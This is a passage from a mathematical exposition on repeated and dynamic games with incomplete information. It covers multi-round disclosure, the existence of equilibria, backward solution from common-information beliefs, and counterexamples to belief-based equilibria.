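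Alice expects 1/4 in either state whether she announces A or sends "unclear", so the plan is an equilibrium. No plan with only one round of disclosure can give her these payoffs. Let $x$ and $y$ be her payoffs in A and B, so that $3x+y=1$ under this plan. With one round, the same $x$ and $y$ must be possible both at a belief of 3/4 or less and at a belief of 3/4 or more. Then $3x+y$ is at least 6/5 for every possible combination of beliefs, and a lottery held before the disclosure cannot bring it below 6/5.

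Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had already found payoffs that can be reached only with two rounds of disclosure. Forges writes that in her 1984 example, two rounds even give Alice a higher payoff in every state than any equilibrium with one round could.

In some games, no fixed number of rounds is enough. Aumann and Hart illustrated this with a geometric example, known as the "four frogs", which Renault describes. Each point has two coordinates, which we can think of as Bob's belief and a simplified one-number payoff for Alice. The process may stop only at $(\tfrac13,0)$, $(0,\tfrac23)$, $(\tfrac23,1)$ or $(1,\tfrac13)$. It moves as follows, with each result having probability 1/2:

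| Current point | Type of step | Stops at | Or continues to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | Lottery | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | Disclosure | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | Lottery | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Disclosure | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

The process takes two steps on average, but may take any number. If it had to stop by some fixed step, the last step could not lead to two different stopping points, because a step changes only one coordinate and no two stopping points share either coordinate. The process would therefore already have been at a stopping point one step earlier, and by the same argument at every step back to the start.

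Forges constructed a repeated game with this pattern, in which Alice's actions serve only as signals. She later recast it as a conversation between an employer and a job candidate who privately knows their taste for varied tasks. Whatever their taste, the candidate does much better if the conversation has no deadline.

Suppose that before a game of this kind begins, the players privately see correlated signals that are independent of the state. Forges proved that the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as in a one-stage problem in which Alice reports the state to a mediator, who recommends an action to Bob. Finitely many linear inequalities describe these payoffs, so characterizing them no longer requires bi-martingales.

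### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Hart's theorem describes all the equilibrium payoffs but does not show that any exist. Sorin proved in *Some results on the existence of Nash equilibria for non-zero sum games* (1983) that an equilibrium exists whenever there are two states. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved in 1995 that every game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium joint plan. Every such game therefore has an equilibrium that needs only one round of disclosure, although other equilibria may need more.

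A joint plan requires a set of beliefs that average to the prior and at which Alice can receive the same list of payoffs. Bob's play after one signal therefore has to match his play after another, and the minimax theorem does not ensure this because it concerns what each player can guarantee separately. Finding these beliefs means finding different points that a map sends to the same place, whereas the fixed-point theorem in Nash's existence proof finds a point that a map sends to itself.

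The Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology is a result of this second kind. It states that every continuous map from the surface of a ball to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. For example, if temperature and pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, then at any moment some pair of opposite places has the same temperature and pressure. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved a related theorem that allows each belief to have a convex set of possible payoffs.

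Renault gives a simplified version of their theorem, which is easiest to understand with two states. Beliefs then lie on a line, and the theorem is about a continuous rule that assigns one of finitely many points to each belief in a closed set. Such a rule must be constant on the interval around the prior, so it assigns the same point to both ends of the interval, and the prior is an average of those ends. With more states, the points can vary along lines, planes or flat surfaces of higher dimension, as long as these have one dimension fewer than the set of beliefs. There are still beliefs on the boundary that share a point and have the prior as an average.

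These results assume that the players see each other's actions. *A parametrized version of the Borsuk Ulam theorem* (2007) conjectures that an equilibrium also exists if the players see only signals about the actions, whatever rule generates the signals.

### When both players have private information

No such existence theorem can hold when both players have private information, because Mertens and Zamir's zero-sum example has no uniform equilibrium.

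Part of Hart's characterisation still holds. Amitai (1996), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, shows that every equilibrium leads to a martingale with certain properties. Conversely, every such martingale leads to an equilibrium if the game satisfies a condition Amitai calls tightness.

The difficulty comes from what the players know about each other, not from uncertainty about the state alone. If both have the same information about the state, they always share a belief about it, which we can treat as the state of a stochastic game. Neyman and Sorin proved in 1998 that such two-player games have a uniform equilibrium payoff.

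### Strategies that tolerate small errors about patience

A uniform equilibrium works in every sufficiently long game, but players may also be unsure how to weigh the present against the future. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, considers every weighting of the stages whose weights sum to 1 and never increase. Two weightings are close if their weights differ only slightly at every stage.

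A zero-sum game has robust optimal strategies if each player can use a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar weightings. More precisely, whatever margin of error $\varepsilon>0$ we allow, some distance $\delta>0$ is small enough that, for any set of weightings within $\delta$ of each other, each player has one strategy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for all of them. The payoff from this pair of strategies must also vary by at most $\varepsilon$ over the set. A general-sum game has robust equilibria if, in the same sense, one pair of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for all nearby weightings and its payoffs vary by at most $\varepsilon$. Here the two players may weight the stages differently.

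For example, let half the weight fall on the first stage and spread the other half equally over the next million stages. Spreading it over two million stages instead changes no weight by more than one four-millionth. In the earlier zero-sum game, which pays 1 at top-left in state A and at bottom-right in state B, suppose that the states are equally likely. The same strategies are close to optimal for both weightings:

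- **Alice** starts by playing top with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, and then reveals nothing more. She earns 3/8 at the first stage and at least 3/16 at each later stage, so she guarantees $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac3{16}=\tfrac9{32}$.
- **Bob** starts by tossing a fair coin, and then uses an approachability strategy. If Alice started with top, he aims to pay at most 1/16 in A and 9/16 in B at later stages, and if she started with bottom, he swaps these targets. Her total is then at most about 9/32 in either state, whichever row she started with.

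Neyman states that every zero-sum repeated game with one informed player has robust optimal strategies, and that every two-player general-sum game of this kind has robust equilibria. The paper proves neither result, and its main theorems do not cover them because those theorems apply only when both players observe the state.

The result for zero-sum games is stronger than the one for general-sum games because each robust optimal strategy guarantees nearly the value by itself, so Alice and Bob can choose theirs separately. In a general-sum game, the two strategies in a robust equilibrium may work only together. If there are several robust equilibria, Alice's strategy from one may be a poor match for Bob's from another, and the equilibria may have quite different payoffs.

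Neyman proves that in a finite zero-sum stochastic game, each player can change their nearly optimal strategy gradually as the weighting changes, by mixing the strategies for nearby weightings. This works because a mixture of nearly optimal strategies is also nearly optimal. But a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium, so for general-sum stochastic games with uniform equilibrium payoffs, Neyman shows only that finitely many strategy pairs are enough to cover all the weightings. If the players see a common random signal before play, they can use it to choose among equilibria, and their strategies can again change gradually with the weighting.

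A zero-sum repeated game without a uniform value cannot have robust optimal strategies. Such strategies would have to work in all sufficiently long games at once, because the averages over these games each give every stage a very small weight and so count as close to one another. Mertens and Zamir's example with two informed players therefore has no robust optimal strategies.

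## Solving backward from shared beliefs

When both players see the state, they can use Shapley's method to solve a finite zero-sum game one stage at a time, starting from the last. When the players have private information, there is no state that both know. But both can compute the belief implied by their shared information alone, and this belief can take the place of the state.

### Beliefs as states, prescriptions as actions

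Kartik and Nayyar divide what a player knows at each stage into common information, which both players know and will go on knowing, and private information. In poker, the bets so far are common information and each player's hand is private. The common-information belief is the probability distribution over the state and both players' private information, given only the common information.

A prescription is a map from private information to action probabilities. In the one-card poker game, "always bet a King, and bet a Queen one time in three" is a prescription. We can think of a player as choosing a prescription first, then looking at their card and applying the prescription to it. If Bob knows Alice's prescription, he can update the belief from her action alone, as he did in that game.

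Each stage then has the same form as a stage of a stochastic game. The players start from a shared belief, choose prescriptions, observe a public event, and update the belief.

### A three-stage game solved backward

In the hidden-state game from earlier sections, Bob pays Alice 1 at top-left in state A and at bottom-right in state B, and nothing otherwise. Only Alice sees the state. With three stages, she has more than four trillion complete plans, but the backward method needs only a short calculation.

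Let $p$ be the belief that the state is A, and let $V_n(p)$ be the value of the total payoff when $n$ stages remain. With one stage left, $V_1(p)=\min(p,1-p)$. With more, Alice chooses a prescription that plays top with probability $a$ in state A and $b$ in state B. Bob pays $pa$ on average if he plays left and $(1-p)(1-b)$ if he plays right, so

$$V_n(p)=\max_{a,b}\Big\{\min\big[pa,\ (1-p)(1-b)\big]+E\,V_{n-1}(p')\Big\},$$

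where $p'$ is the belief after her action. For two stages, this gives

$$V_2(p)=\min\Big\{2p,\ \frac{1+p}{2},\ \frac{2-p}{2},\ 2(1-p)\Big\}.$$

At $p=1/2$ this is 3/4, as we found before by a direct argument.

Now let three stages remain, with $p=1/2$. The two states are mirror images of each other and the expression in braces is concave in Alice's probabilities, so she loses nothing by choosing $b=1-a$ with $a\ge1/2$. She then earns $a/2$ at the first stage, and the belief moves to $a$ or $1-a$ with equal probability. Her total is

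$$\frac a2+V_2(a)=\min\Big\{1,\ 2-\frac{3a}{2}\Big\}.$$

The value is therefore 1, or 1/3 per stage, compared with 1/2 per stage in the one-stage game and 3/8 in the two-stage game. Alice achieves it with any $a$ from 1/2 to 2/3. In the two-stage game she had to ignore her information completely in the first stage, but with three stages she can use a little of it there without reducing her total payoff. If she uses more, her loss in the later stages exceeds her gain in the first.

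Both value functions are minimums of finitely many straight lines. Kartik and Nayyar prove that this is always true when the maximiser knows the state and everything the opponent has seen, even if both players influence the state. They use this to approximate the values of larger games. At each stage, they solve the game for a sample of beliefs, which requires only one convex optimisation problem per belief, and then fit a function of this shape to the results.

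### The virtual game and the expanded game

This calculation lets Bob's belief change whenever Alice's prescription does, as though he could see the prescription, but in the real game he sees only her action. Kartik and Nayyar justify this shortcut for their general model by comparing the real game with two others.

In the virtual game, each player uses only the common information to choose a prescription at every stage, and chance then draws the action. A rule for choosing prescriptions from the common information is equivalent to a rule for choosing actions from the common and private information together, so the virtual game has the same lower and upper values as the original.

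The virtual players still cannot see each other's prescriptions, so they may not agree on a belief. Because both players see all past prescriptions in the expanded game, they can update a single shared belief with a fixed formula, Bayes's rule, that does not depend on their strategies.

If the original game has a value, showing the players so much more information doesn't change it, for the following reasons.

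1. Take any strategy for Alice in the virtual game, and suppose that Bob may now see her past prescriptions. He gains nothing against this strategy. It chooses her prescriptions from the common information, so anyone who knows the strategy can already work out what they were. Her guarantee is the same as before.
2. Alice also has new strategies that react to past prescriptions. Her best guarantee in the expanded game is therefore at least as high as in the original.
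3. By the same argument, the lowest ceiling that Bob can impose is at most as high as in the original.

If we write $G$ for the original game and $G_e$ for the expanded one, it follows that

$$\underline v(G)\ \le\ \underline v(G_e)\ \le\ \overline v(G_e)\ \le\ \overline v(G).$$

If the original game has a value, all four numbers equal it. Perfect recall guarantees that the value exists, by the theorems of von Neumann and Kuhn.

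Two backward calculations give the middle numbers. Let $\pi$ be the shared belief, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ the prescriptions of Alice and Bob, $r_t(\pi,\gamma,\delta)$ the expected payoff at stage $t$, and $\pi'$ the next belief. The max-min and min-max programs are

$$L_t(\pi)=\max_\gamma\min_\delta\big\{r_t(\pi,\gamma,\delta)+E\,L_{t+1}(\pi')\big\},$$

$$U_t(\pi)=\min_\delta\max_\gamma\big\{r_t(\pi,\gamma,\delta)+E\,U_{t+1}(\pi')\big\},$$

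with $L$ and $U$ equal to 0 after the last stage. Averaged over the possible beliefs at the start, $L_1$ is the lower value of the expanded game and $U_1$ is its upper value.

How much work this saves depends on what the players share. If both see the state, the belief reduces to the current state, and each stage is a matrix game that linear programming can solve. If they share nothing, the belief must cover both players' complete observation histories, and each prescription must specify what to do after each one.

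### When the original game has no value

Without perfect recall, the programs give only an upper bound on the lower value and a lower bound on the upper value. These bounds can be loose, as in the earlier game with two teammates who cannot share a coin. The team scores 1 if the teammates match each other and differ from their opponent. The game's lower value is 1/4 and its upper value is 1/2.

Suppose the first teammate chooses at stage 1 and the second at stage 2, with no one seeing anyone else's choice. In the real game, it makes no difference when the opponent chooses, but the programs give different answers:

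- **If the opponent chooses at stage 1,** the second teammate sees both earlier prescriptions in the expanded game and can reply to them. The max-min program gives 1/4 and the min-max program gives 1/2, which are the correct lower and upper values.
- **If the opponent chooses at stage 2,** they see the probability $a$ with which the first teammate plays heads. The rest is an ordinary two-by-two game with value $a(1-a)$. Both programs therefore give 1/4.

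In the second case, the programs give the same answer even though the original game has no value. We can therefore interpret that answer as the value only if we know for some other reason that a value exists.

### A correct value without a safe strategy

The programs produce strategies that are optimal in the expanded game but depend on past prescriptions, which the real players cannot see. Kartik and Nayyar show that this does not matter for Alice if she knows the state and everything Bob has observed. The belief then depends only on her own prescriptions and on public events, so she can compute it herself. Playing the prescription that the program gives for each belief is then an optimal strategy for her in the real game.

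They prove no such result for Bob, and a version of rock-paper-scissors shows why. Alice secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors at stage 1, and Bob chooses at stage 2. The winner gets 1 from the loser. Let $r$, $s$ and $t$ be the probabilities that the shared belief assigns to Alice having chosen rock, scissors and paper. If Bob plays rock, she earns $t-s$ on average, because paper beats rock and scissors loses to it. The value at this belief is

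$$\min\{\,t-s,\ s-r,\ r-t\,\}.$$

The three terms add up to 0, so their minimum is never positive. It is 0 only when all three choices have probability 1/3, so Alice should choose uniformly at random.

At that belief, Bob gets 0 whatever he does, so "always rock" is optimal for him in the rest of the game. But it is not optimal in the whole game, because Alice can switch to paper and win every time. His only optimal strategy in the whole game is to choose each action with probability 1/3.

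Optimal strategies are interchangeable only within the same game. If the belief about Alice's hidden action is fixed at 1/3 for each action, the rest of the game is a zero-sum game in which all of Bob's strategies are optimal and interchangeable. In the whole game, Alice controls the belief, so Bob also has to consider what each of her hidden actions would earn. Against "always rock", paper earns her 1, rock 0 and scissors −1. These payoffs average to 0, the value of the game, but Alice has a reason to choose paper.

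Poker programs run into this problem when they recompute their strategy for the rest of a game during play. One remedy is to record how much each hand the opponent might hold was worth to the opponent under the original strategy, and to accept a new strategy only if it makes none of those hands worth more.

### Equilibria that depend only on beliefs

In a belief-based equilibrium, each player's action probabilities depend only on the common-information belief and a summary of that player's private information, such as the state they currently see, rather than on the full history. Both players update the belief by Bayes's rule, assuming that both follow the equilibrium prescriptions.

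In the min-max calculation on the expanded game, the belief follows the prescriptions that the players actually use, but in a belief-based equilibrium, if Alice secretly changes her prescription, Bob updates his belief as though she had not.

To find such an equilibrium backward, we therefore need, at every belief, prescriptions that are best replies given how the belief will change, and an updating rule that changes the belief as those prescriptions imply. Kartik and Nayyar warn that earlier algorithms of this kind need a fixed point at each stage, and that one may not exist. Their own programs avoid this problem but may not give both players a strategy for the real game.

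Tavafoghi and colleagues argued that belief-based equilibria always exist in finite zero-sum games. Their proof has three steps.

1. **Continuity is enough for one stage.** Suppose that the payoffs from the next stage onward vary continuously with the belief. If every player must use each action with at least a small probability, Bayes's rule always applies, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives prescriptions with a matching updating rule. Letting the small probability go to 0 gives a solution for the stage.
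2. **A unique payoff is continuous.** In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff for any given belief. An existing theorem says that this payoff changes continuously with the prior.
3. **The argument can be repeated.** There are no payoffs after the last stage, so continuity holds there. By the first two steps, it then carries back through every earlier stage.

The second step has a gap because the first step requires each type's payoff to be continuous, but only the average over types is unique. Each type's payoff matters because a player who knows the state chooses actions based on the payoff in that state. In the one-stage version of the game with a hidden state, the average payoff is continuous, but Alice's payoff in state A jumps from 1 to 0 as $p$ passes 1/2, and no choice of equilibrium at $p=1/2$ removes the jump.

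Tavafoghi and colleagues left the general-sum case open but conjectured that, in every finite game of the kind they studied, one can pick an equilibrium at each belief so that the payoffs vary continuously with the belief. The same one-stage game is a counterexample, because Bob has only one optimal action on each side of 1/2.

### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

A belief-based equilibrium may not exist, even in a two-player zero-sum game. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, which refutes Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis's conjecture that such equilibria exist in a wide class of games with observed actions, whether or not they are zero-sum.

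The state is + or − with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She publicly chooses either to keep the state or to flip it to the other one. Keeping it earns her a small bonus, which we set to 1/12. (Any bonus between 0 and 1/3 would do.) Bob sees whether she kept or flipped the state, but not what the state is. He then plays left or right and pays her:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Final state + | 2 | 0 |
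| Final state − | 0 | 1 |

If Bob thinks the final state is + with probability 1/3, either column costs him 2/3 on average. At any other belief, he has a column that costs him less. Alice therefore wants him to have this belief after both of her actions. She can arrange this by keeping + with probability 1/3 and keeping − with probability 2/3:

- **After "keep",** the final state is + with joint probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ and − with joint probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$.
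- **After "flip",** the final state is + if it was − before, with joint probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, and − if it was + before, with joint probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$.

In both cases the final state is + with probability 1/3. Alice keeps the state half the time, so the game is worth $\tfrac23+\tfrac1{24}=\tfrac{17}{24}$ to her. She has no other optimal strategy, because any change in her probabilities moves Bob's belief away from 1/3 after at least one action, and she loses more from this than she could gain by collecting the bonus more often.

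For this to be an equilibrium, Bob has to make her willing to randomise in both states. The only way to do so is to play left with probability 1/4 after "keep" and 5/12 after "flip". Her total payoffs are then:

| Original state | Keep | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| + | 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12 | 7/12 |
| − | 1/12 + 3/4 = 5/6 | 5/6 |

Bob has to play left less often after "keep" to offset the bonus. But his belief about the final state is 1/3 after either action, so a belief-based strategy must play left with the same probability in both cases. To make Alice indifferent, that probability would have to be 11/36 when the original state is + and 13/36 when it is −, so no single probability makes her indifferent in both states.

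No other equilibrium could be belief-based, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of optimal strategies, and here each player has only one. Bob can find a best reply using the belief alone, because both columns give him the same payoff. But he cannot use the belief alone to choose among his best replies in the way that keeps Alice's strategy optimal. The same difficulty arises in rock-paper-scissors.

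Tang and colleagues insert an idle stage before Bob's move because their strategies may use the most recent actions as well as the belief. Alice's choice is then no longer among the most recent actions when Bob moves. Adding more idle stages could rule out strategies that remember any fixed number of recent stages.

In their version, Alice also observes the final state directly. This violates an assumption of Tavafoghi and colleagues' theorem that every sequence of private observations has positive probability whatever the players do. Tavafoghi and colleagues say they can drop this assumption when actions are observed, as they are here, so the example already contradicts that extension. Letting Alice see only the original state satisfies the assumption, and she can still work out the final state from her own action. The game is otherwise unchanged, so the theorem is false even under its stated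 assumptions if the current state serves as the summary of her private information.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) make a weaker claim in a later paper on the same approach, *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*. They say that equilibria of this kind "may not always exist" and that the backward method finds one if every step has a solution. They give an example in which every step does.

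None of this affects the value. In the example, the max-min and min-max programs both give the value 17/24 and Alice's optimal strategy.

### What the players can safely forget

In the example, Bob only has to remember whether Alice kept or flipped the state. Tang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the players summarise their private information suitably but remember the whole public history. However, the public history they must remember keeps growing.

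A less obvious solution is to define the belief over both the original state and the final one. The belief then depends on Alice's action, because the two states are certainly the same after "keep" and certainly different after "flip". Bob can then base his action on the belief. Including the original state can thus determine whether an equilibrium exists, even though that state has no effect on anyone's future payoffs.

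In *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) study rules for summarising information that do not depend on the players' strategies, such as "remember only the latest observation". The common-information belief usually does depend on strategies, because what an action reveals depends on the strategy behind it. They give one condition under which there is always an equilibrium in which players use only the summarised information, and a stronger one under which summarising preserves every equilibrium payoff. Whether any summary that depends on strategies can offer similar guarantees is an open question.

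Belief-based equilibria do exist in several special cases, in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones:

- **The belief does not depend on strategies.** Suppose that all actions and observations become public one stage later. The only private information is then each player's latest observation, and nobody's strategy affects what the others believe about it. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that each stage is then an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium.
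- **Players can ignore what they know.** Suppose that each player sees a separate state that no one can influence, and that a player's own state affects only the others' payoffs. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody uses their private information.
- **Nobody cares what they reveal.** Tang and colleagues prove existence when a player's private information is useful only to others whose actions do not affect that player.

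In their counterexample, Alice's information matters to Bob and his reply matters to her, so it fits none of these cases.

### Carrying sets of payoffs backward

In a general-sum game, even the average payoff from the next stage onward may not be unique. When it isn't, a backward calculation that keeps only one continuation for each belief misses some equilibria. For example, it cannot find the punishment plan from the earlier two-stage game, because that plan continues differently after different first actions even though nobody has learned anything about future payoffs.

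The solution is to carry back the whole set of equilibrium payoffs. Suppose that Alice and Bob first play a prisoner's dilemma:

| First stage | Bob: soft | Bob: tough |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: soft | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice: tough | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

After seeing each other's actions, they each choose a café or a park. If both choose the café, each gets 3. If both choose the park, each gets 1. Otherwise they get nothing. The second stage has three equilibria, in which each player gets 3, 1 or 3/4. (In the last one, both choose the café with probability 1/4.) The set to carry back is therefore

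$$E_2=\{(3,3),\ (1,1),\ (\tfrac34,\tfrac34)\}.$$

To go back one stage, we assign an element of $E_2$ to each of the four possible first-stage outcomes and add it to the payoffs in the table. The result is a one-stage game, and its equilibrium payoffs belong to $E_1$. We then repeat this for every possible assignment. When neither player randomises at the first stage, the results are:

| First-stage actions | What follows | Total payoffs |
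|---|---|---|
| Both tough | The same equilibrium after every outcome | (4, 4), (2, 2) or (7/4, 7/4) |
| Both soft | Café if both were soft, otherwise park | (5, 5) |
| Alice soft, Bob tough | Café after this outcome, otherwise park | (3, 6) |
| Alice tough, Bob soft | Café after this outcome, otherwise park | (6, 3) |

For example, a player who plays tough when both should play soft gains 1 now but loses 2 later. If the calculation kept only one continuation, both players would play tough at the first stage and neither could get more than 4.

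Randomising at the first stage adds more payoffs. In every equilibrium the method finds, the players also play an equilibrium after every outcome, so it relies only on threats they would be willing to carry out. With more stages, we compute $E_t$ from $E_{t+1}$ in the same way. If the players also have private information, there is one such set for each shared belief, and we must use Bayes's rule to determine which set applies after each public event.

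With private information, each element of a set must also list the payoffs of every type. This makes the method useful even in zero-sum games. In the example of Tang and colleagues, let $q$ be Bob's belief that the final state is +, and list what Alice gets from him in the final states + and −. If he plays left with probability $\lambda$, the list is $(2\lambda,\,1-\lambda)$. The sets are

$$E(q)=\begin{cases}\{(2,0)\} & \text{if } q<\tfrac13,\\ \{(2\lambda,\,1-\lambda):0\le\lambda\le1\} & \text{if } q=\tfrac13,\\ \{(0,1)\} & \text{if } q>\tfrac13.\end{cases}$$

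If we must pick one list for each belief, the payoffs jump at $q=\tfrac13$, and no choice gives an equilibrium at the first stage. Keeping the whole set of lists lets us use a different one after each of Alice's actions. Taking $\lambda=\tfrac14$ after "keep" and $\lambda=\tfrac5{12}$ after "flip" gives the equilibrium that belief-based strategies miss.

At $q=\tfrac13$, every list in the set has the same average, $\tfrac13\cdot2\lambda+\tfrac23(1-\lambda)=\tfrac23$. The max-min and min-max programs use only this average, so they need a single number for each belief. In a general-sum game, the average can also vary within the set, so a backward calculation has to keep track of both the lists and their averages.
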